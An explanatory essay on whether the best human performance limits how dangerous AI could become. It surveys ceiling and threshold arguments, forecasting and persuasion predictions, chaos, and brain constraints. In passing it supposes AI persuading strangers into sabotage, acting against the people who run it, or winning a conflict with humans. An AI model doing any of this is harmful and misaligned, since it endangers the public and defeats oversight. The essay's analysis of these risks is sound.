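# Human performance as a benchmark for how dangerous AI could be

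## What it means to judge AI danger by human performance

People who want to know how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system could become often look first at what the most skilled humans have done. If nobody has ever managed some feat, it seems far-fetched that a machine could, and so does any danger that depends on it. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over when that inference holds.

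Persuasion is one area where people might judge AI danger by human performance. Someone warned that a chatbot might talk a stranger into a harmful act, such as sabotaging the pumps at a waterworks, may object that no human can do that reliably. Con artists work through many targets to find one who pays. Cult leaders need months, and most of the people they approach walk away. If the most gifted persuaders in history could not talk an arbitrary person into wrecking something against their own interests, the skeptic sees no reason why a machine would do better.

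In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that human persuaders are already close to the limit, but the words "at their own cost" restrict this claim to getting people to act against their own interest. Talking someone into a small donation is a different task and may well have a different limit.

### Ceiling, threshold and unit

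Comparing AI with humans can mean three different things, though the doubter may treat them as one. The comparison can be used as a ceiling, a threshold or a unit. The ceiling claim is that the best human performance at a task is at or near the best that any system could achieve. The threshold claim is that AI becomes dangerous only once it passes the best humans, which is a claim about how much skill it takes to do serious harm. Using human performance as a unit makes neither claim and only expresses an AI's results in familiar terms, much as horsepower states an engine's output without implying that horses limit what engines can do.

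Chess ratings measure people and programs on the same scale. In the Elo system, a 400-point lead in rating predicts that a player will win about ten points for every one lost. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* raises the question of whether Stockfish, a free program that would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, is very good at chess or whether people are bad at it, including Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest player ever. Ratings can't answer this, because the gap would be the same either way. Safety testers similarly compare AI with a human baseline, which is a measured human score or completion time.

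Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, the ceiling claim holds in noughts and crosses, because a careful ten-year-old never loses and no machine can improve on that. But human performance is useless as a unit there, since every competent player gets the same result, and it doesn't mark a point beyond which machines become dangerous.

A four-digit door code shows how human performance can be a threshold for danger without being a ceiling or a useful unit. At two seconds a try, a person needs about five and a half hours to go through all 10,000 codes, and somebody will notice. The lock becomes unsafe once a device can enter codes much faster than a person. Nothing stops a device from working that fast, so human speed is not a ceiling, and codes per second describe the device's speed better than a human comparison would. In chess, human performance serves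 only as a unit. Programs have surpassed the best humans, so it is not a ceiling, and nobody is less safe as a result, so it is not a threshold. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford takes comfort from the fact that chess players have lived with superhuman machines for decades.

Public argument often blurs the threshold. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as telling an interviewer in 2015 that if machines exceed human intelligence, they "could be very powerful relative to us". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* attacks the idea that "breaching this barrier" endangers humanity. Bostrom's claim is weaker than a strict threshold, because he warns about machines above the human level without saying that machines below it are safe. Concluding that they are safe requires a separate argument that only machines above that level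 are dangerous.

### The ceiling argument

Put the ceiling and the threshold together and the doubt about the chatbot becomes a general argument:

1. In the tasks that matter for catastrophe, the best humans already perform near the task limit, the best performance that the task itself allows, whoever or whatever performs it.
2. Causing a catastrophe would take performance well beyond that of the best humans.
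3. So AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

The argument is valid. Nothing can perform beyond the task limit, so if the best humans are close to it, nothing can be much better than they are. But both premises must be true, and premise 1 must hold for every task that could lead to catastrophe. Showing that humans are near the limit in persuasion wouldn't show that they are near the limit in designing a virus or breaking into a power grid.

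Those who think the best humans are already near the limit accept premise 1. To be fully reassured, they must also accept premise 2, but not all of them rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, propose premise 1 for two areas, persuasion and forecasting political events. They expect AI capabilities to keep rising, and they base much of their optimism on people keeping control of what AI systems are in a position to do.

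Those who think human ability is far below what is possible reject premise 1, either by arguing that it is false or, more modestly, by arguing that nobody has given a good reason to believe it. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the modest argument about intelligence in general in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He says AI progress will level off somewhere, but no compelling argument places that point at the human level or anywhere else. Pinker, a psychologist, had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that runs from animals through people to machines, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers with a joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans because every object is big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. This reply works for large gaps in ability, but Pinker's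 objection still holds for small ones, which is a reason to consider premise 1 task by task.

A third group thinks AI can be dangerous whether or not it exceeds the best humans. They reject premise 2 without having to dispute premise 1. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that the chess program beats every human even though it does not understand every position better than every human. An AI might likewise win a conflict with people while remaining worse than they are at many things. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that even an unreliable system can cause major harm if it has access, authority and too little oversight.

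Rejecting either premise removes a reason for reassurance but does not show that catastrophe is likely. Someone could believe that human persuaders are far from the limit and that catastrophe would take no more than human skill, yet still think catastrophe unlikely because defences are good or because nobody will build the system in question.

### How far the best humans are from the limit

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. It depends heavily on how one states the task. A perfect game of ten-pin bowling scores 300, and plenty of people have bowled one, so the headroom for a single best game is zero. Nobody averages 300 over a season, so the season average does have headroom. The doubter's word "reliably" changes the task in the same way. Some persuaders have talked somebody into something terrible once, but humans have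 a much poorer record of doing it on demand.

The best human performance on a task is sometimes limited by human bodies and brains, and this human-specific limit may lie well below the task limit. Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, because people lose track of the intermediate results, but computers do it easily. *Intermediate Superintelligence* contrasts multiplication, where computers lead by an astronomical factor, with chess, where they win nearly every time but by a smaller margin, which the essay compares to an assault rifle's advantage over a musket. For open-ended work such as software engineering, it raises the possibility that difficulty climbs so steeply that talented humans are already close to the useful maximum, but it leaves the question open. That is probably the right approach to any new task, because a severe human-specific limit in arithmetic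 is weak evidence of one in engineering.

The surroundings can also set the task limit. The same essay mentions an assembly-line worker, who cannot go faster than the line, and a support agent, who can only talk as quickly as the customer. Even a brilliant replacement would be no faster at either job unless somebody changed the job.

Some tasks have irreducible error, which is the error that remains even for an ideal performer with the same information, because the outcome is partly random. Suppose a bent coin lands heads seven times in ten. An observer who knows only this does best to call heads every time, and will be wrong on 30 per cent of tosses however intelligent they are. That 30 per cent is irreducible error. Someone who tries to match the coin, calling heads at random on 70 per cent of tosses and tails on the rest, is wrong 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If that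 second guesser were the best human, the other 12 percentage points would be headroom.

We can learn little from a high error rate until we know how much of it is irreducible. The irreducible part depends on what information is available. If a camera tracked the coin's spin, an ideal performer with that information would make fewer mistakes. Anyone who uses irreducible error to support the ceiling claim has to assume that the machine has no better information than the humans had.

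### Capability and power

Premise 2 links capability, which is what a system can do at a task, to power, which is how far it can change its surroundings. Having one often doesn't mean having the other. A locksmith has the skill to open most doors in town, but a caretaker with a master key needs no skill to open every door in one building, and ordinarily has more power there.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* observes that physicists do not run the world, and that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Power in human societies comes largely from authority and trust, which let one person direct the work of many. Power also takes equipment. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a historian's estimate that Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the atomic bomb, took 4 per cent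 of the Manhattan Project's budget of almost $2 billion, while 80 per cent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress that scientists alone would not have produced the bomb.

These cases are a reason not to assume that being very capable means being very powerful, but they are weaker evidence that capability is harmless. Although Trevithick stayed poor, a Britain with many people like him built a global empire, according to the same essay. Because an AI system is easy to copy, a group like that is a more natural comparison than one person. Copying also raises throughput, the amount of work or text that a system produces in a given time. A call centre full of telephone swindlers does far more damage than one swindler, even if they are all equally capable.

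The distinction also helps with a puzzle in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a 2026 essay that regards machines as already smarter than people but finds daily life much the same. One explanation is that friction from rules, habits and missing equipment keeps capability from becoming power. Another is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, in which case the headroom was always small. Only the second explanation supports premise 1, because friction can ease. If someone connects an AI to payment systems or laboratories, it gains power without becoming more capable.

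### Which humans?

Both premises mention "the best humans", but the phrase is vague. The human range is the span between the weakest and strongest individual performance at a task. The reference point might be the median person, a trained expert or the record-holder. It might also be an organised group, with or without tools.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses two very different human benchmarks. It compares "human-level" AI with the median person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which it defines as a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work"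 but does not specify which humans. A system could satisfy the charter on an ordinary reading and fall far short of DeepMind's standard for superintelligence.

The same chess app can be superhuman, human-level or hopelessly outclassed, depending on which humans it is compared with. Stafford mentions that the app on his phone plays at grandmaster level, which means a rating of about 2500. It would beat the median person every game and be an even match for an ordinary grandmaster. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and by the Elo rule the app would take about one point in ten games from a player of that strength. A team of top grandmasters would presumably do at least as well as the record-holder, and a beginner who copies moves from Stockfish would do better than any of them.

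The human benchmark depends on which tools the humans are allowed to use. Genewein and colleagues limit their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence and use it to match any result. Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. Both choices are defensible, but they suit different dangers. If the danger is a criminal with an AI model, the right comparison is with defenders who have AI models of their own. But assuming that people have an AI system's faithful help rules out the danger that the system will act against the people who run it.

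Someone who doubts that a chatbot could talk a stranger into a harmful act, because no human can, is comparing it with one very persuasive person working alone. Organizations such as intelligence services and extremist movements do recruit strangers into harmful acts. They use money, patience and many recruiters, and they rely largely on searching for the few people who will agree. If these organizations are the benchmark, the doubter's claim has to be narrowed to say that no human can persuade a randomly chosen person through conversation alone.

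## The view that the best humans are already near the limit

If an organised group is a fairer benchmark than one person working alone, a group with good tools may be fairer still. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on comparing AI with humans who have such tools in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions adapted. The claim that the best humans are already near the limit takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay, but it comes with two testable predictions.

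### Tools rather than brains

Like Pinker, they doubt that a single scale can measure intelligence across species. They focus instead on power, which they see as what matters for AI's effects. People today can alter the planet's climate, which their distant ancestors could not do with much the same bodies and brains. The difference comes from knowledge and tools, and in that sense modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

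The AI researcher François Chollet had made a related argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a still better one, until AI far surpasses human ability. Chollet objected that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He imagined a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thought a superhuman brain placed in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

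Chollet also expected bottlenecks. He argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, so the growth of science had not made discovery any faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply largely accepts his description of recent science but disputes his claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new laboratory experiments, other bottlenecks might limit the speedup in progress to fiftyfold. That figure is a guess, but a fiftyfold speedup would still be large. Other bottlenecks only reduce the value of better thinking, and Chollet needed to show that they reduce it to almost nothing.

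He expected civilisation as a whole to produce superhuman AI eventually, so he was not claiming that the best humans are near the task limit. But like Narayanan and Kapoor, he argued that human ability lies largely outside the brain, which changes what counts as the best human performance. If people may use tools, a weakness of the human brain leaves room to outperform people only where no tool makes up for it. A computer, for example, makes up for poor mental arithmetic.

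History is better evidence that tools matter than that brains don't. Over the past 10,000 years, tools changed enormously and brains hardly at all, so we can't infer from this history what a much better brain would have added. We would need a case where brains differed too. MIRI's example is chimpanzees, who depend on their bodies and surroundings as we do, yet humans far surpass them.

### Where speed decides

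Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people are slow, which is how they explain why the human half of a human-computer chess team can hardly do better than play whatever the computer recommends. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, because few require long chains of rapid calculation or very fast reactions. When a task does require them, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the rest.

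A program can also practise chess quickly and without hurting anyone. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Developers of self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but it took them more than two decades because mistakes on a road hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy. Such a delay would limit how fast a machine could overtake humans and give people time to respond, but it wouldn't lower the task limit.

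They conclude that there are "relatively few" real-world cognitive tasks in which AI will far surpass humans as it did in chess. That wording allows for exceptions, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of their essay, proposes predicting protein structures and proving theorems as two. It argues that slowness wasn't what held people back in either case. Two exceptions don't refute the claim, but they make it harder to use speed to predict where the next one will be.

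### The two predictions

In many other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor think irreducible error is high and human performance is essentially at that level already. They name two areas and make a prediction about each:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

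The forecasting prediction compares AI with trained humans, particularly teams, and especially teams with "simple automated tools". An AI that forecasts better than the average member of the public, or better than a single expert but worse than a group, would therefore not disprove it. Teams are not always stronger than individuals. MIRI notes that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. But forecasters can pool their estimates by taking an average, which is much easier than agreeing on a plan in chess.

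The condition about self-interest excludes much of the existing research on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without being persuaded by an AI, so a £20 donation doesn't show that a model could get someone to do something dangerous. The researchers who ran the study acknowledged this limitation.

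"Meaningfully" is the vaguest word in the predictions. The essay says it is unclear how much allowance to make for small, familiar human weaknesses such as poor calibration and limited patience. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. If those events happen only 80 per cent of the time, a simple correction will fix most of the problem, so an AI that beat humans on calibration alone would have an advantage they could mostly remove with a spreadsheet. Impatience is harder to excuse. A chatbot might be no more convincing in any one conversation than a good recruiter, but keep talking every night for a year to a hundred thousand people. If patience counts as a minor matter, the prediction still holds, even though the chatbot may have recruited far more people than any human could.

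In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a trained team of forecasters with simple tools can extract almost everything the data contain. They think the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, unlike those in chess, where a huge amount of calculation gives the machine a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander had objected that there was no evolutionary reason for people to be as good as possible at forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim was never about biology. They also think irreducible error can change, since better polls reduce it and AI research might teach human forecasters to make better use of the data.

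It is quite believable that the best human forecasters are already near the limit when predicting an election with plenty of good polls. It is less obvious for a question like whether a government will fall within six months, when the clues may be scattered through thousands of local news reports in several languages. Reading them all is mostly a matter of speed, the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor concede humans have.

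The early results are disputed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both predictions are already failing, while *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on one leaderboard. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about 70–30 odds that AI forecasters will eventually be far better than the best humans.

### Counting the machine on the human side

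*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not more intelligent than people using AI is roughly true by construction. If AI is compared with a human using AI, every improvement in the AI also improves the human-AI pair, so the AI can never surpass it.

If AI is compared with people who can use it, AI has not overtaken people even at chess, because someone who copies the computer's moves will always do as well as the computer. According to the same critique, Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that "centaur" teams of a human and a computer were stronger than the best computer alone, although the human had become useless by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use chess as their example of machines far outperforming humans, so this comparison can't be what supports the claim that the best humans are already near the limit.

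The best reply is that the predictions do not depend on the remark about people with AI, because they compare AI with trained people who have simple tools, and the AI could win. The remark is more useful as a claim about power, since criminals who use AI will face defenders who use it too.

The remark can also mean that people with AI do better than AI alone because the people contribute something, which isn't true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist more and more of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. Anyone who has commissioned software knows how much effort goes into specifying what one wants. The human contribution didn't last in chess, and whether it will last elsewhere is an open question.

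The reply is weaker if the meaning of "simple automated tools" can change over time. Narayanan and Kapoor say that advances in AI may improve both sides of their comparison. If the latest language model counts as a simple tool that forecasters may use, no result could show that AI had beaten them. Whoever runs the comparison has to specify the permitted tools in advance, much as Genewein and colleagues do when they limit their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010.

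If humans became powerful through tools and accumulated knowledge, an AI with access to the same tools and knowledge could too. MIRI put a form of this argument to Chollet, asking why the fact that human intelligence is mostly external would slow down an AI with a fast, continuous connection to its own tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that people can decide which tools an AI gets. This is a reason for optimism about control, but it doesn't depend on human performance being near the limit.

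In July 2026, Narayanan was still thinking of humans and AI as a combined unit. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the published version of a conference keynote, ends with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". He also says that the normal-technology framework is right unless and until some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. The 2025 guide had already conceded that its authors were more likely to be wrong if that happened, although they expected obstacles outside the software to prevent it from leading to superintelligence. The 2026 titles in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, cover subjects such as software engineers, legal services and government intervention, but not forecasting or persuasion. The April 2025 wording, read with the guide, is therefore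 the best version of the view to test.

### Why extra precision buys little foresight

Narayanan and Kapoor say that much error is irreducible but don't explain why in much detail. One reason is chaos. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, point out that headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Predicting a chaotic system is one of the hard tasks, because small uncertainties grow exponentially.

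Suppose you are forecasting the position of a drifting object, and your error doubles every day. You start with an error of 1 millimetre, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches about a metre. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts ten days. An instrument twice as precise gives you one more day. For twenty days you need an instrument a thousand times as precise, and for thirty days a million times. Forty days would require a starting error of about a hundredth of the width of an atom. In general,

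days of useful forecast = log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error).

This is what Heninger and Johnson mean when they say that greater precision brings only logarithmic returns. More intelligence may help build a more precise instrument, but the returns will still be logarithmic.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and 5 centimetres from its neighbours. Two balls travelling on parallel paths a tiny distance apart strike the curved edge of a disc at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time they reach the next disc, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least twice the gap divided by the radius, which is (2 × 5) ÷ 2 = 5. After twelve bounces it has grown about 244 million times. An uncertainty the width of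 an atom has become 2.4 centimetres, so the ball could either hit the next disc or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width without making its speed less certain, so no intelligence could predict the game any further.

The weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. Short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that this is because forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day of forecast.

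Chaos could also limit persuasion. If the brain amplifies tiny uncertainties, even a superintelligence couldn't always foresee how somebody would respond, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. Nobody knows how much of human behaviour is like this. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim, that nobody could reliably predict what a particular person will do in the long run, "clearly false", since some behaviour is predictable far in advance. It treats the weaker claim, that some of what the brain does is chaotic, as the interesting one. Even if individuals are unpredictable, this gives a population only limited protection, because the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable when the details aren't. A swindler can profit from knowing that three people in a thousand will pay without knowing who they are.

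### Whether humans have reached the limit

We can prove that prediction has a limit without knowing how close people are to it. On the same pinball table, a well-engineered launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would have an error larger than the disc's radius by the fourth bounce. With atomic precision, that would not happen until the twelfth bounce, so even this low limit is three times as far as the launcher gets.

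A limit on prediction also doesn't directly imply a limit on skill. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that an idealised table with no players can't show how good pinball players can get, even human ones. Heninger's account of professional players partly supports the objection. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that score well and bring it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits what they can do, but it also shows that players can get very good at a game whose chaotic part nobody can predict.

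Chaos can sometimes be removed altogether. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes that rapid vibration will force it upright and keep it there. A burglar who can't predict when the guard will look at the monitors can cut the power to them. The argument from chaos could rule out a dangerous plan only if every version of the plan depended on an unpredictable step that nobody could avoid or control.

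Chollet had appealed to a more general limit, the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. For example, of all the possible sequences of coin tosses that begin with a thousand heads, half have heads next and half have tails, so betting on heads does no better on average than guessing. MIRI accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because possible sequences don't all occur equally often in the real world, and it is sensible to bet on heads after seeing a thousand in a row.

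When data contains patterns, some methods find more of them than others. MIRI gives the example of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two-thirds, which is sensible if the tosses are independent. But if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule will settle on one-third for every toss, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss almost perfectly. Someone who knew only Laplace's rule might well have mistaken its remaining errors for errors that no method could avoid.

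The question is whether people still have patterns left to find, as in the case of Laplace's rule, or have already found nearly all of them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that there is no principled reason to assume that few remain. It adds that any argument for that conclusion must not also rule out further human progress, which nearly everyone expects. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since they expect better data and training to keep improving human forecasts. Their view only requires that, at any given time, trained teams already get almost everything out of the data they have.

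Chaos theory can't establish that the best humans are already near the limit in predicting elections or acts of self-harm. Both are much messier than pinball, and nobody has calculated a limit for either like the twelfth bounce in pinball. Heninger and Johnson prove a low ceiling only for particular systems, and they say there are undoubtedly many tasks that could be done much better than humans do them. Narayanan and Kapoor call their own claim about forecasting a hypothesis, and it still has to be tested by comparing trained teams with machines on the same questions.

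## The view that human ability sits far below what is possible

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much error anyone could avoid on particular tasks. The opposing view is that the human brain evolved under pressures that had little to do with physics, politics or computer code, so it would be surprising if the best human performance were the best possible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a well-known picture of this view in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008).

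### Yudkowsky's two scales

Yudkowsky says that in everyday life intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds we deal with socially. He draws this range as a line, then draws a second, wider scale. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end of it, and the rest of the line is empty.

He puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He calls any genetic difference between them "engine tweaks". Their brains differ much more in design from a chimpanzee's than from each other, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which man was the genius.

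The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributes their disagreement to a cultural gap, because he grew up with science fiction about computers the size of planets.

Hofstadter had a point, because the line has no units. Yudkowsky's spacing is reasonable if the line measures how similar two brains are in design. But if it measures contributions to physics, the chimpanzee and the village idiot are both at zero and Einstein is far above them. Judging danger requires a line that measures results, and Yudkowsky assumes without argument that we can infer distances in results from distances in design.

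This doesn't necessarily weaken his conclusion. If a few tweaks to one design separate a village idiot from Einstein, then small changes to a brain can have enormous effects on what it achieves. It would be odd if evolution had found all the useful changes.

The diagram also assumes that something could occupy the empty space on the right. Yudkowsky's candidates come from fiction, such as Deep Thought, Douglas Adams's computer, which deduced the existence of income tax before anybody connected its data banks. He admits that generalising from fictional evidence is a fallacy. The diagram is a good reminder that the people we meet may not cover the whole range of possible minds, but evidence that anything lies beyond them has to come from elsewhere.

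### What holds brains back

Some of that evidence is physical. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), lists constraints on the brain that have nothing to do with how useful extra intelligence would be. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits brain volume. Brains use a lot of energy, which limits the number of cells. As neurons multiply, their connections take up a larger share of the space and leave less for computation. The ion channels that produce neural signals are also somewhat unreliable.

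Computers escape most of these constraints. A data centre can fill several warehouses and draw millions of times as much power as a brain. Sotala sees no obvious reason why the benefits of intelligence would start to run out at exactly the level that human biology allows. He also mentions the possibility that the benefits were shrinking all along but were still large enough for evolution to keep increasing intelligence.

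Signals in the brain are also slow. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through billions of cycles. This ratio exaggerates the computer's advantage, because the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once and a single processor cycle does little. It is fairer to compare how long a whole task takes. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds.

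Speed creates headroom only if the task has a deadline or if thinking for longer improves the answer. Yudkowsky points out that if an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month (12 × 16 × 30), far more than anyone has. But the calculation leaves out the reading, failed attempts and experiments that usually come before an insight. A faster brain would speed up some of this work, but not the experiments.

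In *Superintelligence* (2014), as Sotala summarises it, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours. It could think faster, consist of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system, or be at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The physical arguments mostly support the first two, but the third depends on whether a much better design than the brain exists.

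Evolution gives some reason to think that human ability sits far below what is possible. According to Yudkowsky, people evolved to hunt deer and then to argue cleverly that they deserved more of the meat, and he suspects that the arguing required most of the brainpower. He compares Einstein doing physics with such a brain to someone building the fastest car ever made out of jelly.

This argument is stronger for physics than for persuasion. If Yudkowsky is right that better persuaders got a larger share of the meat, evolution has been improving human persuasion for a very long time, so persuaders may be closer to the limit of what is possible than physicists are. But they only had to be more persuasive than their neighbours to get the larger share, so they may still be far from that limit.

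The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Sotala draws two conclusions from this, both taken from a later paper by Yudkowsky. The first is that evolution must have improved the brain's design as well as its size. Brain size can change quickly under selection, so if size were all that mattered, our ancestors would probably have reached human intelligence much sooner. The second is that steady gains in intelligence can't always require exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold difference in size accompanies such a large difference in ability. Weather forecasting, where returns are poor, may therefore be a bad guide to other uses of intelligence.

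### Copies and shared memory

Human experts can't copy their skill to other people, so a hospital that wants a second brilliant surgeon has to find one or spend years training one. A company can copy an AI system, including everything it has learned, and run as many copies as it can afford.

That number may grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls each year to a quarter of what it was the year before, and they consider this estimate conservative. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost slightly less than $1,000 in ten years. They warn that the trend may not last and that more advanced systems may need much more computing power.

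Copies of an AI system can also directly pool what they learn. Sotala observes that people forecast better in teams than alone, but each team member has to read much of the same material, and members can exchange findings only as fast as they can write and read. Genewein and colleagues describe a way that many copies could combine the adjustments each makes to its own model while learning.

More copies don't always produce better answers. If a thousand copies of a mediocre forecaster all misunderstand an election in the same way, averaging their forecasts won't help. But when copies can search separately for something that is easy to recognise once found, such as a flaw in a program, each extra copy improves the chance that one of them will find it.

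Some human weaknesses may even be useful. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people have to form deep models of the world and of each other because they can take in and give out information only slowly. A machine that communicates much faster might not need such models and so might not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give AI systems some grasp of human concepts, but they don't know whether it is enough.

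They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for groups of AI systems. Their standard for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of experts. They also consider calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They don't adopt this second standard, partly because it could be much harder to meet. But a machine could pass it, unlike a contest against people who use AI.

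### What human expertise suggests

Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how easily. Since there is no good theory of intelligence to answer this, he turns to research on human experts. He treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal, and divides it into recognising patterns and simulating what will happen next.

One of his examples of pattern recognition comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and strangely quiet, and the lieutenant ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about. He made the decision because the fire wasn't behaving like the kitchen fires he knew, though he first attributed it to extrasensory perception.

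Sotala sees the clearest human weakness in mental simulation. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He went wrong mainly because the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had promised. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, and relied mostly on their ideology.

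Computer models can already handle tens of thousands of variables. An AI might do considerably better than the professor if it could build an explicit model of Poland, notice that the government was being cautious, and add that as another variable. But Sotala warns that human working memory isn't like a computer's memory, which anyone can expand by adding chips. Working memory may depend on how well a person separates relevant from irrelevant information, so an AI would need better algorithms as well as more hardware.

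Sotala also looks at the best participants in a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran. These "superforecasters" predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on it, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala infers that modest improvements in method can bring large gains in foresight. That may be right, but the tournament compared people with other people, so it doesn't directly show how far the best forecasters fall short of what is possible.

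A field can also become more predictable as people get better theories and data. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters reliable signs to look for. Sotala thinks individual behaviour may become more predictable in the same way. By 2015, researchers could use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. Some of the error in judging people had looked irreducible but came from not using the available data. Knowing somebody's personality is still a long way from controlling what they do.

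Sotala uses a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people to see whether greater intelligence stops helping near the top of the human range. Within the top 1 per cent in ability, 20 per cent of the lowest quarter earned doctorates and 3.8 per cent earned patents, compared with 32 and 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter. Among people with one-in-10,000 ability, 19 per cent earned patents.

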